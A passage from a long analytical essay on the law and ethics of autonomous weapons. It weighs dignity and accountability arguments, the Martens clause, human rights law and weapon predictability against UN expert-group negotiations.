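Other critics think the argument is too generous to human soldiers. Heller (2023) writes that nearly every critique of autonomous weapons depends on the idea that they are unacceptable because they are not human. According to Shany and Shereshevsky, Heller insists that anyone who counts a soldier's possible compassion must also count the times when soldiers show none and deliberately kill civilians. Heyns himself calls human compliance with IHL "appallingly low". The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* says that if machines make war less cruel, "dehumanizing"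 it may not be a bad thing. Sharkey (2018) lists the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher among earlier critics of the appeal to dignity.

*Crimes of Dispassion* counters that the case for autonomous weapons is often just as idealised, and that mechanised killing also dehumanises the people who order it, because authorisation and routine weaken their moral restraint. Rosert and Sauer similarly fear that a society in which no soldier bears the burden of killing will lose touch with humanitarian norms, and Heyns expects it to try less hard to avoid war. Evidence could support or refute these predictions about behaviour. They also apply, at least partly, to remotely piloted aircraft.

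Shany and Shereshevsky can largely avoid Heller's objection because they rely on a soldier's ability to refuse and make no claim about how often soldiers are kind. Asaro responds that a person in the chain is necessary but not sufficient. The person also needs training, information and time to deliberate, and someone who approves a stream of targets without them may be "no better than an automaton". This qualifies the fourth step, because an officer who approves strike requests without reading them has not weighed the death of anyone targeted.

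### A control standard or a ban on targeting people

Critics often complain that dignity has no agreed definition. Rosert and Sauer answer that "civilian", "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering" are vague too, and lawyers still work with them. This reply is fair but incomplete, because different accounts of dignity support different rules, as three cases show.

| Proposal | A drone attacks soldiers unless a supervisor stops it | A person approves each soldier as a target | A munition hunts crewed radars with no supervision |
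|---|---|---|---|
| Asaro | Forbidden | Allowed, given time and information | Forbidden |
| Heyns | Allowed if the supervisor can really intervene | Allowed | Unclear |
| Shany and Shereshevsky | Allowed if the supervisor can really intervene | Allowed | Forbidden, unless it would greatly reduce suffering |
| ICRC | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed within limits |

Since 2021 the ICRC has urged states, for ethical as well as legal reasons, to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest. Autonomous weapons by definition choose their own targets, so banning their use against people means requiring a person to select or approve every human target. This is a strict standard of human control, because having a supervisor who can veto an attack is not enough to meet it.

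The ICRC's rule avoids the circularity objection because an inspector does not have to decide what proportionality requires to find out whether a weapon's sensors search for human beings. The rule is not redundant either, because it would forbid the drone on the trail.

The rule follows less clearly from dignity. The crew of a radar have as much dignity as a soldier on foot, yet the ICRC would let a munition kill them by attacking the radar. One could answer that the munition selects radars, not people, so the crew die much as they would under shellfire. But Heyns wrote that bystanders who die incidentally are even more clearly reduced to objects, so this answer would not satisfy him. Taken to its conclusion, the dignity argument leads to something like Asaro's rule, which covers every use of lethal force.

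The principle of distinction helps explain the ICRC's line between people and objects. A soldier can stop being a lawful target within a minute, by surrendering or being wounded, whereas a radar stays the same kind of target. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* combines moral principles with concern for consequences and reaches a similar conclusion, allowing full autonomy for some defensive weapons against objects and restricting it for lethal ones.

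The dignity argument barely applies to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles or a munition that attacks uncrewed radars in a desert, because neither targets people. It therefore supports a rule about human targets, but campaigners need another argument for requiring meaningful human control over attacks on other targets.

### The Martens clause

Some lawyers think that a moral objection of this kind already has legal force through the Martens clause, which first appeared in the preamble to a Hague convention of 1899 and has a modern version in Additional Protocol I. Under the modern version, in cases "not covered by this Protocol or by other international agreements", civilians and combatants keep the protection of legal principles that come from custom, from "the principles of humanity" and from "the dictates of public conscience". The mention of combatants matters because the dignity argument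 is largely about them.

On the weak reading, the Martens Clause is a reminder that customary law still applies to weapons that treaties do not mention, and humanity may guide how lawyers interpret unclear rules. On the strong reading, humanity and public conscience are sources of law in their own right, so a weapon that offends them is illegal even if no treaty or custom forbids it. Shany and Shereshevsky describe an intermediate use in which the clause fills gaps, and note that scholars still dispute its scope.

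The wording favours the weaker readings. The clause protects people through "principles of international law" that derive from humanity and conscience, so an advocate has to identify a legal principle, and showing that many people are appalled isn't enough. The clause also applies only to cases that existing agreements don't cover, so whether it applies depends on the dispute it is supposed to settle. American officials consider autonomous weapons already covered, because the duties on attack apply to every weapon. Human Rights Watch considered them not covered in its 2016 memorandum, because no existing law specifically addresses weapons without meaningful human control.

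Human Rights Watch then argues from the principle of humanity, citing the ICRC's view that humanity requires compassion and an ability to protect. It notes that machines feel no compassion and concludes that human control would give humanity a role in selecting targets. This conclusion is reasonable as policy, but the legal argument is incomplete. Rifles feel no compassion either, so advocates must show that compassion must be exercised when a target is selected rather than when an officer decides to launch the weapon.

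The ICRC has tried to derive a rule this way before, and key states and commentators largely rejected the result. Its 2009 guidance used humanity and military necessity to derive a duty to use the least harmful means, even against lawful targets. Shany and Shereshevsky think their own argument is stronger because nobody disputes that IHL permits force without requiring it. But they also worry that if humanitarian lawyers interpret "humanity" too broadly, military lawyers will do the same with "necessity", and they would prefer a new treaty rule. Rosert and Sauer are wary of the Martens Clause because it draws campaigners into another legal dispute. The clause is more useful for arguing that states should write a rule than for proving that they already have one.

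### Polls and the public conscience

Because the Martens Clause refers to public conscience, campaigners cite opinion polls. Rosert and Sauer report that 55 per cent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons in a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter. In a 2018 YouGov poll, 71 per cent of Germans opposed handing control of weapons in warfare to AI. International online polls by the Open Roboethics Initiative and Ipsos also found opposition, which seemed to be growing.

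The American and German figures are not directly comparable, because the questions differ. Someone might object to giving AI control of weapons in general and still accept a ship's gun that automatically fires at missiles. A majority of 55 per cent is also weak support for a "dictate" of conscience.

In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz, co-author of the 2015 paper on human control, tested how stable such answers are. Earlier polls had asked Americans about the weapons without any context, whereas his two survey experiments varied the circumstances. Support for developing autonomous weapons rose when respondents considered that other countries or armed groups might build them, and people became much more willing to use them when doing so would protect American troops.

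A defender of the public conscience could say that principles remain valid even though people often abandon them under pressure. Many people might approve of torture in a ticking-bomb scenario, but Heyns argues that such scenarios do not make torture acceptable. If this defence is right, the public conscience is different from majority opinion, and polls can't prove what it requires.

Horowitz's result is a bigger problem for Sparrow, whose argument depends on a shared convention that sending a robot to kill is disrespectful. Few people would drop their objection to mutilating corpses because the enemy had started doing it. If opposition to autonomous weapons weakens as soon as a rival has them, the convention against using them is not yet like the one against mutilating corpses. Rosert and Sauer describe the public reaction as mostly visceral, and expect that to help a campaign based on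 dignity. They may be right, but a visceral reaction can also change when people are asked a different question.

### Human rights law

Human rights law refers to dignity far more often than the law of war does. In 2015 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights stated that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets "should be subject to meaningful human control". The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main United Nations treaty on civil and political rights, wrote in its General Comment 36 on the right to life that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions. It said states should not put them into operation, in war or peace, until it is established that their use conforms with the right to life and other relevant law.

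These texts carry some weight, but they are not independent of each other or of the scholarship. Heyns helped to draft the African text and sat on the United Nations committee when it adopted the other. *Programmed to Obey* has two authors, one of whom did the same. In its statement, the committee asks states to establish conformity but leaves open the central question of whether an autonomous weapon can conform.

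Human rights law continues to apply in war, but where it conflicts with IHL on the conduct of hostilities, IHL normally prevails because it is the more specialised law. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that the two do not conflict on whether a human must make the choice to kill, because IHL does not address that question. IHL also has few rules on privacy and data protection, and scholars already look to human rights law on those subjects during armed conflicts. On this view, human rights law is the more specialised law on whether being targeted by a machine violates a person's dignity.

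The analogy with privacy is clever but strained. Choosing whom to attack is central to IHL, while data protection is peripheral, so IHL's silence on how to make that choice may mean that states left the method to commanders. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that human rights law has almost never governed targeting decisions and that states may not accept their argument. They add that the right to life is not absolute in this respect, so a weapon that complied with IHL much better than soldiers do might still be permissible.

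Appealing to the right to life also risks circularity. That right forbids "arbitrary" killing, and as Heyns explains, lawyers decide whether a killing in combat was arbitrary by applying IHL. If the drone's attack on the water carrier complied with IHL, it was not arbitrary in the usual sense. To reach a different result, Heyns has to add that a killing is arbitrary whenever no human deliberated about it, which is already the first step of the dignity argument.

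The dignity argument for human control is more promising outside combat. The African Commission requires police officers to remain personally in control of the release of force, and policing has no permissive law of targeting that conflicts with this requirement. In war, the argument's prospects depend partly on whether other states share Norway's view that the wording of the GGE's September report still brings in human rights law.

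## Whether human control closes gaps in accountability

Unlike the dignity argument, which concerns the people an attack is meant to kill, the accountability argument concerns people killed unintentionally, so it also applies to weapons that target only vehicles or radars.

Suppose an officer releases a munition that searches ten kilometres of country road for tanks during the two hours before dawn, and that in tests it mistook one civilian vehicle in 2,000 for a tank. There is a curfew, and scouts who watched the road for three nights saw no civilian traffic. Enemy jamming makes a data link useless. A bus carrying thirty villagers away from shelling comes down the road with its headlights off, and the munition destroys it, killing everyone on board. The officer had taken every feasible precaution and reasonably expected no civilian harm, so releasing the munition was lawful.

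### The officer's guilt

A prosecutor would probably start with the officer. According to SIPRI (2022), proving such a war crime typically requires showing that a human being acted, that the act seriously violated IHL, and that the person had a guilty state of mind and took part in a way the law recognises, such as by committing or ordering the crime.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians, even if no one dies. The prosecutor would have to prove that the officer aimed the attack at civilians, but the officer aimed it at tanks. Launching a disproportionate attack is a separate crime, but it requires knowledge that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive, and the officer expected no civilian harm.

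Under Article 30 of the Statute, people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The second condition covers attackers who are practically certain of the result. The officer knew that the munition occasionally makes mistakes, but a one-in-2,000 chance of misidentifying a vehicle that probably wasn't there is far from practical certainty.

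By contrast, a general who uses the same munition all summer is practically certain that it will destroy some civilian vehicle. If the munitions come across 10,000 civilian vehicles, and each independently has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being mistaken for a tank and hit, they will hit five on average, and the chance that they hit at least one is over 99 per cent. A prosecutor would still struggle to call this an attack directed at civilians, because a general who orders a summer of shelling can be just as certain that some shells will go astray.

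Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, considers a more culpable defendant, who deliberately uses a learning system to commit a crime. Even then, the system's unpredictability may make it hard to prove that the defendant was aware of what would follow.

Other tribunals have accepted a lower standard of intent than the ICC. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that the crime of attacking civilians covers recklessness, but not negligence. The ICRC reads "wilfully" in Additional Protocol I the same way, to include someone who isn't certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. Suppose the test report had warned that the munition mistakes one bus in five for a tank in poor light, and the officer released it knowing that evacuation buses were using the road. That officer might well be guilty under the Protocol, but probably not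 under the Rome Statute. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) describes the ICC as reaffirming the stricter standard in its Katanga case, although SIPRI treats the question as still open for unlawful attacks.

The officer in the original case took no unjustified risk and so would not be convicted under a recklessness standard. *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (Bo, 2021) examines the state of mind that prosecutors must prove when people attack with semi-autonomous weapons or AI support. According to the Asser Institute, Bo found that even the lower standards would not be met in most scenarios, partly because automation changes the conditions in which people make decisions.

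Carelessness is usually not enough either. Forgetting to ask about evacuation buses would probably have breached the officer's duty of precautions, but neither treaty makes such a failure a war crime. Some states punish certain negligent war crimes under their own law, and others could discipline the officer. The gap in international criminal law therefore includes unlawful attacks by careless people as well as lawful accidents.

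### The officer's superiors and the programmers

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of crimes that they fail to prevent or punish. Article 28 of the Rome Statute covers a military commander who "should have known" that forces under the commander's effective control were committing crimes and who did not take reasonable measures. Because negligence can be enough, lawyers often propose this doctrine as the way to close the gap.

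If the prosecutor charges the colonel above the officer, the prosecutor must first show that a subordinate committed a crime. The officer committed none, and a munition cannot commit one because it has no state of mind. SIPRI reports that some scholars compare a commander's relationship with an autonomous weapon to the relationship with a soldier. Even if a court accepted that comparison, it would not help the prosecutor much, because a soldier who honestly mistakes a bus for a tank commits no crime. The colonel would therefore have had no crime to prevent or punish.

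The programmers are even harder to hold criminally responsible. Under the Rome Statute, a person is liable for assisting a crime only if they acted for the purpose of facilitating it, and the programmers did not write the tank-recognition software to help kill villagers. They may also have finished it before the war began, which would make it hard to show the connection to the armed conflict that a war crime requires.

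### The state's responsibility

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. A claimant has to show that somebody's conduct is attributable to the state and breached an international obligation. The conduct of the officer and the planning staff is easy to attribute because they are agents of the state. A private software company's conduct is harder to attribute, unless the company was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

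The claim is more likely to fail on whether the law was breached. In 2021 the United States told the GGE that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland had argued in 2017 that states remain responsible for unlawful acts and resulting harm caused by their autonomous weapons, including through malfunctions. The two statements do not necessarily conflict, because the Swiss one leaves open whether an honest mistake is unlawful.

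Lawyers also disagree about whether a state is responsible when its forces mistakenly hit civilians, such as those on a bus, and nobody was at fault. If the law requires only that commanders act reasonably, a claim over the bus fails. If hitting civilians by mistake breaches the duty of distinction regardless of fault, the claim succeeds and the state owes reparation.

The claimant might instead look for an earlier failure, such as poor training or an inadequate legal review. But states have agreed on few standards for such reviews. According to SIPRI, these failures rarely lead to a claim unless connected with a more basic violation, such as an attack on civilians.

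### What a control requirement is supposed to add

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made an influential version of the accountability argument in a 2007 article, *Killer Robots*. He argued that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. In his view, the programmers can't be held responsible if they warned that the machine might act unexpectedly, the commander can't be if the machine really chooses its own targets, and the machine can't be because nobody can punish it. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. The argument is strongest for machines far more independent than a munition whose officer chose what it would target, where and for how long.

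*Mind the Gap* (2015), published jointly by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, makes the legal version of the argument. Human Rights Watch warned that programmers, manufacturers and soldiers could all escape liability, and that civil law would not reliably fill the gap left by criminal law. Harvard Law School stressed that this would mean no deterrence of future crimes and no retribution for victims.

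Supporters of human control can therefore reply to the redundancy objection by pointing out that an army can follow the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions and still kill thirty villagers without anyone being held accountable. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the GGE in March that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. A control requirement would ensure that someone knows enough about the weapon, and has enough power over it, to be fairly held accountable for what it does.

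In *Command Responsibility*, Miller (2021), a US Army lawyer, defines meaningful human control as the control that responsible command requires. Under this definition, commanders must understand what the weapon can and can't do and pass this on to their forces. They must be able to limit at least when and where it operates, but they do not have to approve each target. They must also be able to investigate effectively when it does something unexpected.

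Miller's main example is also a weapon that searches for tanks, with a slightly higher false-alarm rate than a human's. Its commander could restrict it to stretches of road far from towns, use it when traffic is light, and put up roadblocks. By these standards, the officer in the bus case had control when the munition was released. Whether the officer keeps that control depends on whether investigators can find out why the munition mistook a bus for a tank.

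Miller accepts that nobody may be criminally liable for the first accident of this kind, and compares it to a satellite-guided bomb that misses because of an unexpected guidance error. The commander must then have the accident investigated. A commander who doesn't, and who keeps using the weapon where it might malfunction again, could be criminally liable. If investigators can't explain what the weapon did, commanders will probably have to restrict its use severely or stop using it.

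This advice is sensible, but it does more to address a second strike on a bus than the first. Miller's claim that only the first unintended action is truly unforeseeable fits a guidance fault that engineers can find and repair. But image-recognition software might misread the first bus because its headlights were off and the second because of the luggage on its roof, and a defence lawyer would call both accidents unforeseeable. The threat of prosecution is also weaker than it sounds, because if the first strike was an accident, there was no crime for the commander to punish, and a prosecutor would probably have to prove recklessness about the second.

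Miller's model is also partly redundant, because its first two conditions largely repeat the duty of precautions. The condition about investigation adds more. States must already investigate suspected war crimes, but no rule expressly requires them to use weapons that leave enough evidence for an investigation. According to a United Nations transcript, a delegate from Utrecht University proposed at the GGE's September session that states keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them reconstruct how a weapon had functioned. An army could comply with such a rule without anyone supervising the weapon in flight, so the rule would improve accountability without adding much human control.

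### Accidents that already leave nobody guilty

American officials reply that responsibility never leaves people, and few dispute this. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 stated that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". But an officer can be responsible for deciding whether to release a munition, make that decision properly, and not be guilty of the thirty deaths that result.

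Heller objects more persuasively that the law already tolerates such outcomes. A normally reliable cruise missile may malfunction and kill civilians, and a soldier may genuinely mistake a vehicle for a tank and attack it. Neither event makes anyone a war criminal. Heller argues that the accountability gap matters for autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the one human soldiers already leave.

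Whether autonomous weapons leave a larger accountability gap than human crews depends partly on how one measures it. Take the earlier example of a thousand attacks, in which crews hit 30 wrong targets and an autonomous system hits 10. Suppose that six of the crews' mistakes were reckless enough for a conviction and that nobody is guilty of any of the system's. Nobody can then be convicted for 24 of the crews' mistakes or for any of the system's 10, so the gap is larger for the crews by number but larger for the system by share, at 100 per cent against 80. On these numbers Heller is right, and it would be odd to prefer the crews because more people could be punished for their mistakes.

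Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that nobody has good statistics on human errors in targeting. Armies also mostly plan to combine people with AI, so many errors will have mixed causes. Bo accepts that an accountability gap already exists but denies that it is inevitable. Bo quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan on how blame disappears in ordinary air strikes. The analyst feels pressured to give an unrealistic casualty estimate, the commander trusts what looks like good information, and everyone can blame flaws in the intelligence. Software adds more people to this chain, including those who label the training data.

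The strikes that Hathaway and Khan describe are a stronger argument for a control requirement than the bus case, in which nobody is at fault. The strikes may involve several faults, but each person can blame somebody else. A rule that fixes in advance who must check the target, who sets the limits and who may extend them would make it harder to shift the blame.

The victims' families may care more about compensation. In *War Torts* (2022), Crootof proposed that states pay for civilian harm in war whether or not the attack was lawful. The families could then receive money without proving fault, and states would have a financial reason to choose safer weapons. The scheme would not punish anyone, but a control requirement would not lead to punishment in this case either.

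### The danger of a scapegoat

Naming a responsible person can also misplace blame. Bo cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who found that as automated systems took over more of the flying, responsibility stayed focused on the pilot. When supposedly foolproof technology failed, people blamed the nearest human operator. Bo sees a similar tendency in some cases involving self-driving vehicles.

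A control requirement could have the same effect if an army met it by having a lieutenant watch twelve munitions on a screen, with a few seconds to stop any of them. The lieutenant would be the obvious person to blame for the bus, while those who bought the munitions and decided that one supervisor was enough might escape attention. A war crimes court would still have to find a guilty state of mind, which gives the lieutenant some protection, but a disciplinary board might need much less.

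Miller's version reduces this risk because a high level of command would probably investigate, and could discipline, a superior who had misinformed subordinates about the weapon's reliability. But a treaty that required only "a human" to be in control would not protect the lieutenant in this way.

### Whether breaking a control rule would be a crime

The December draft would have required states to ensure individual accountability, suppress violations and investigate incidents, but would not have made it an offence to use a weapon without enough human control. No treaty yet requires such control.

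If a future treaty required a person to watch the munition over a data link wherever such a link would work, the effect on the officer would depend on whether states also made breaking that rule a crime. The table applies to an officer who never knowingly accepted a serious risk to civilians.

| What happened before the bus was hit | Existing law | A control rule without an offence | A control rule with its own offence |
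|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming made a link impossible | Nobody guilty | Nobody guilty | Nobody guilty |
| The officer carelessly chose a munition without a link | Precautions probably breached, but no war crime | The state also breaks the new rule, but still no war crime | The officer is guilty of the new offence |
| The officer had a link but carelessly stopped watching | As above | As above | The officer is guilty of the new offence |
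| The officer watched and honestly mistook the bus for a tank | Nobody guilty | Nobody guilty | Nobody guilty |

A human control requirement that created no offence of its own could still help a prosecutor when someone was at fault. Additional Protocol I requires states to punish grave breaches that result from a failure to act "when under a duty to do so". A duty to supervise could therefore support a charge against someone who saw in time that a munition was heading for a civilian bus and let it strike. But Article 57 already requires people to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, so the new duty would matter mainly for someone who deliberately avoided looking.

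This route may also be unavailable at the ICC. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that a person seems able to commit a crime by failing to act only if the crime is defined by its result. The Protocol's crimes of unlawful attack require death or serious injury, whereas the Rome Statute's are defined by conduct. Bo nevertheless expects prosecutions to shift towards failures to supervise, because people will increasingly be supervising. When Bo's article appeared in May 2025, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system.

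Breaking the new rule might also serve as evidence of a person's state of mind. SIPRI notes that using a weapon outside the circumstances approved in its legal review can help prove intent or knowledge. Ignoring a clear rule about data links could similarly help prove recklessness, at least in courts that accept recklessness as a basis for guilt.

The CCW's mines protocol requires states to impose criminal penalties on people who break its rules and wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians, but not on everyone who leaves a minefield unmarked. A treaty on human control that followed this model would not require states to punish the careless officers in the table.

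An offence of using the munition without the required supervision would add to existing law because it would apply even if the officer meant no harm and the bus never came. It would punish the officer for breaking a safety rule, as armies already do in other contexts, rather than for the thirty deaths. Its drafters would have to decide whether it also applied to the people who chose the weapon and staffed the control room, because covering only the person at the screen would make Elish's problem worse.

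## Whether control secures predictable effects that the law does not

An offence of releasing a weapon without enough supervision punishes people for taking a risk, so somebody has to know roughly how large the risk was. The officer in the bus case knew because the munition had mistaken one civilian vehicle in 2,000 for a tank in tests. Supporters of human control worry more about weapons whose error rate is unknown, or whose error rate in tests no longer holds in actual use.

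### Why people struggle to foresee what the weapon will do

Some of the uncertainty would remain even if a munition worked without error, because the person who releases it doesn't know exactly what it will strike, when or where, and so doesn't know who will be nearby.

Software trained on examples adds another problem. Engineers usually give a program thousands of labelled pictures, rather than rules for recognising a tank, and the program adjusts itself until its answers match the labels. If most of the tanks in the pictures stood on bare earth and most of the lorries on tarmac, the program may have partly learned to recognise the ground. It will then do well on test pictures from the same collection but mistake a lorry in a muddy field for a tank, possibly while reporting high confidence. Snow, smoke and battle damage can present a weapon with scenes unlike its training data, and the enemy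 will deliberately try to do the same.

Networks make this harder still. On the blog EJIL: Talk!, the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that in a networked system the sensor that spots a target, the component that validates it and the weapon that attacks it may all change with circumstances, so people may not be able to say in advance which combination will make up the weapon. Ten sensors, five programs and ten launchers allow 500 combinations, and testers may have tried only a few of them.

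### Predictability, reliability and explainability

Predictability is how well people can tell beforehand what a weapon will do in given conditions. Reliability is how often it works correctly. Explainability is how well people can understand why it did what it did.

A weapon can be predictable, reliable or explainable without being all three. A gun that always jams in extreme cold is predictable in those conditions but not reliable. A program that classifies 999 in 1,000 vehicles correctly is quite reliable, but its designers may be unable to predict which vehicle it will get wrong or explain the error afterwards. A landmine is easy to explain and usually works, but the soldier who laid it can't predict who will step on it.

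Delegates to the GGE sometimes meant different things by these words. According to a United Nations transcript, a delegate from Nottingham University defined reliability as the probability that a system functions correctly. Pakistan's delegate had described it a day earlier as behaving consistently in the way people anticipate. A rifle that always shoots half a metre to the left is reliable only by Pakistan's definition. Russia's delegate complained that the terms were unclear and offered to help define them.

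In another United Nations transcript, Pakistan's delegate also said that people need predictability and reliability to judge an attack before it happens, and explainability and traceability (being able to reconstruct what the system did) to investigate it and hold someone accountable. Whether the law already secures foreseeable effects is therefore mainly a question about predictability.

### Two weapons with the same average

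Suppose an army has used each of two weapons in 100 attacks on similar military vehicles. Weapon A killed one civilian in every attack. Weapon B killed no civilians in 99 attacks and 100 in the other. Both average one civilian death per attack. Suppose also that destroying one such vehicle would justify up to three civilian deaths.

The proportionality rule requires a commander to judge, before an attack, what civilian harm "may be expected". Additional Protocol I does not define "expected", and whether a control requirement makes effects more predictable than the law does depends on what the word means.

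| Meaning of "expected" harm | Weapon A | Weapon B |
|---|---|---|
| The average over many attacks | One death: lawful | One death: lawful |
| The most likely result of this attack | One death: lawful | No deaths: lawful, and better than A |
| The whole range of possible results | One death: lawful | A 1% chance of 100 deaths: open to dispute |

Statisticians use "expected" to mean the average, and by that measure the weapons are identical. In ordinary English the word is closer to "most likely", which favours B, the weapon that occasionally kills a hundred people. Only a commander who considers the whole range of outcomes has a reason to treat B as more dangerous, and the Protocol does not specify how small a chance of disaster the commander may ignore. A commander applying the proportionality rule can therefore distinguish between the weapons, but the rule doesn't clearly require it.

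B is not obviously worse than A, since both kill the same number of people on average. One reason to think it is worse is that it gives little warning. After ten attacks with A, the commander has ten deaths to explain and can stop using it. If each attack with B carries a 1% risk of disaster, there is a 37% chance that 100 attacks will cause no deaths, and an army could easily adopt B on that record. There is also a 26% chance that 100 attacks will include two or more disasters.

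Another reason is that copies of the same software share the same faults. If an army launches fifty copies of B in one day and they fail independently, there will rarely be more than two disasters. But if the fault appears only in a certain kind of fog, and such fog covers the front on one day in a hundred, all fifty will fail on that day and kill 5,000 people, even though the average number of deaths is the same. Human crews make mistakes too, but fifty crews are less likely to make the same mistake on the same day.

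Whether a control requirement would help depends on what it requires. Having an officer approve each launch does nothing by itself, because the officer knows nothing about the next launch of B beyond its record. A supervisor who could see B going wrong and stop half of its disasters would cut B's average to half a death per attack. The supervisor could do little about A if its victims die from the ordinary blast of a well-aimed warhead. Keeping B away from any place where more than five people gather would reduce its worst result to five deaths, and its average to 0.05 deaths per attack if it still fails once in 100 attacks.

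### Article 51(4), testing and legal review

Critics of a new requirement can reply that IHL already covers a machine that might attack anything. Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those with weapons that people cannot aim at a specific military objective or weapons whose effects they cannot limit, such as a spreading disease. The machine would probably fall into one of these two categories.

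Less extreme weapons go through testing and legal review. Testers find out how often and in what conditions a weapon fails, and reviewers can restrict its use to the conditions in which it works. According to a United Nations transcript, the American delegate said at the GGE that the rules on attack always require some assessment of a weapon's anticipated effects. An officer who has no idea what a weapon will do cannot make that assessment, and so should not launch it.

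Supporters of predictability language have made much the same argument. Switzerland's delegate asked how anyone could comply with IHL without being able to predict a system's effects. According to a United Nations transcript, the delegate from Utrecht University acknowledged that predictability is not a separate legal requirement, but called it an "implicit operational necessity" for complying with the duties of precaution and proportionality. If they are right, complying with existing law already requires being able to predict a weapon's effects.

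This is a strong objection, but Article 51(4) requires that a weapon's effects can be limited, not that they be predictable. A munition with a small warhead and a small search area has limited effects even if nobody can predict what it will hit within that area. Weapon B can be aimed and works properly 99 times in 100, so a reviewer would probably not call it indiscriminate by nature.

Testing also has limits. If a weapon fails disastrously in one of every 100 attacks on average, the chance of *n* tests without such a failure is 0.99 to the power *n*, which first falls below 5% at 299 tests. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence takes 2,995 tests without a disastrous failure. Simulations make that many tests practical, but the results apply only to conditions like those in the tests.

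Delegates argued about how closely tests must resemble war. Ukraine's delegate wanted simulations to reproduce the actual circumstances of use. The Utrecht delegate objected when the chair removed the word "variable" before "environments", because an army could then satisfy the text by testing in a few settings unlike those where it planned to fight. Britain's delegate thought simulations were unnecessary where other evidence could establish how a weapon performs. Stop Killer Robots had argued in March 2026 that more complex systems could not be reliably tested in the way the draft proposed. This concern is justified for any weapon that changes its software or combination of sensors after the tests, but the claim is too broad to apply to every complex system.

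### The ICRC's ban and its limits on use

In 2021 the ICRC recommended that states expressly prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, those designed or used in a way that prevents people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining their effects. It proposed limits on the types of target other autonomous weapons may attack, on the duration, area and scale of their use, and on the situations in which they are used, such as keeping them away from civilians. It also wanted people to be able to supervise these weapons and intervene in time. Its delegate described the same approach to the GGE in September 2026, and in November the ICRC again urged states to preserve meaningful human control.

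The ban would reach some weapons that Article 51(4) probably does not. A reviewer could reject a weapon because its makers cannot adequately explain or predict its behaviour, without showing that it strikes civilians and soldiers alike. This is also the ban's main weakness. Suppose a learned system far outperforms any crew in thousands of realistic tests, but nobody can explain how it recognises its targets. If "sufficiently" explaining its effects requires explaining how it recognises targets, the ban would force the army to use something worse. If a good test record is enough, the ban is closer to existing law. The American delegate objected to this kind of requirement in the GGE's draft, saying that IHL contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon.

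The limits on use reduce uncertainty even when nobody has measured it. If groups of civilians enter a search area at random, on average one every 24 hours, the chance that at least one arrives during a search of *t* hours is 1 − e^(−t/24). That is 8% for two hours, 39% for twelve and 95% for 72, the flight time of the desert munition. Halving the area would roughly halve the rate of arrivals. A planner who doesn't know the true rate still knows that a shorter search of a smaller area is safer.

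Limits on time and area are less effective against software that misidentifies objects, because a program that mistakes buses for tanks can do so in the first minute. It helps more to keep the weapon away from roads that buses use and to limit the types of target, since a radar's signal is generally easier to recognise than a vehicle's outline.

Several governments resist fixed limits. China's delegate found the references to duration and geographical scope too restrictive and wanted to keep only the reference to types of target, arguing that different battles call for different ways of complying with the law. The American delegate said that IHL does not impose time limits on weapons in the abstract. Both descriptions of the law are reasonable, but if existing law sets no such limits, a treaty that set them would add to it.

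### "Sufficiently" and "adequately" predictable

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 prohibited the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. States were also to ensure that those responsible can "adequately" anticipate and control the effects. The draft did not use the word "predictable". Later drafts restored it, along with "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable", in a paragraph on understanding a weapon's capabilities. In August the chair removed "adequate" from that paragraph as ambiguous, and added that a weapon's effects must be predictable as well as its operation.

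On 2 September Türkiye's delegate objected that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for learning systems, and that without a qualifier the text might seem to require a guarantee that nobody can give. Australia, Singapore, Britain and Japan also wanted "sufficiently" or "adequately". The next day's draft put "adequately" back only before "reliable", left "predictable" without a qualifier and dropped "explainable". Türkiye asked for another qualifier. Pakistan's delegate replied that nobody was seeking absolute predictability and that Pakistan would consider any qualifier, as long as the concept stayed in the text.

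By then the two sides hardly disagreed about the adverb. The United States and Israel wanted to delete the whole paragraph, and Israel's delegate said it was unclear what standards the terms set or how they related to IHL. The group's adopted report omits both the language on predictability, as Hankyoreh 21 noted, and the December draft's prohibition. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), the instrument that states agreed in November to develop has no clear content, so delegates may still bring the language back.

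The qualifier is also open to the circularity objection. Australia's delegate explained that a system should be predictable enough to inform human judgment and ensure compliance with IHL. That is sensible, but an engineer who wants to know whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable would have to return to IHL's rules on proportionality and precautions.

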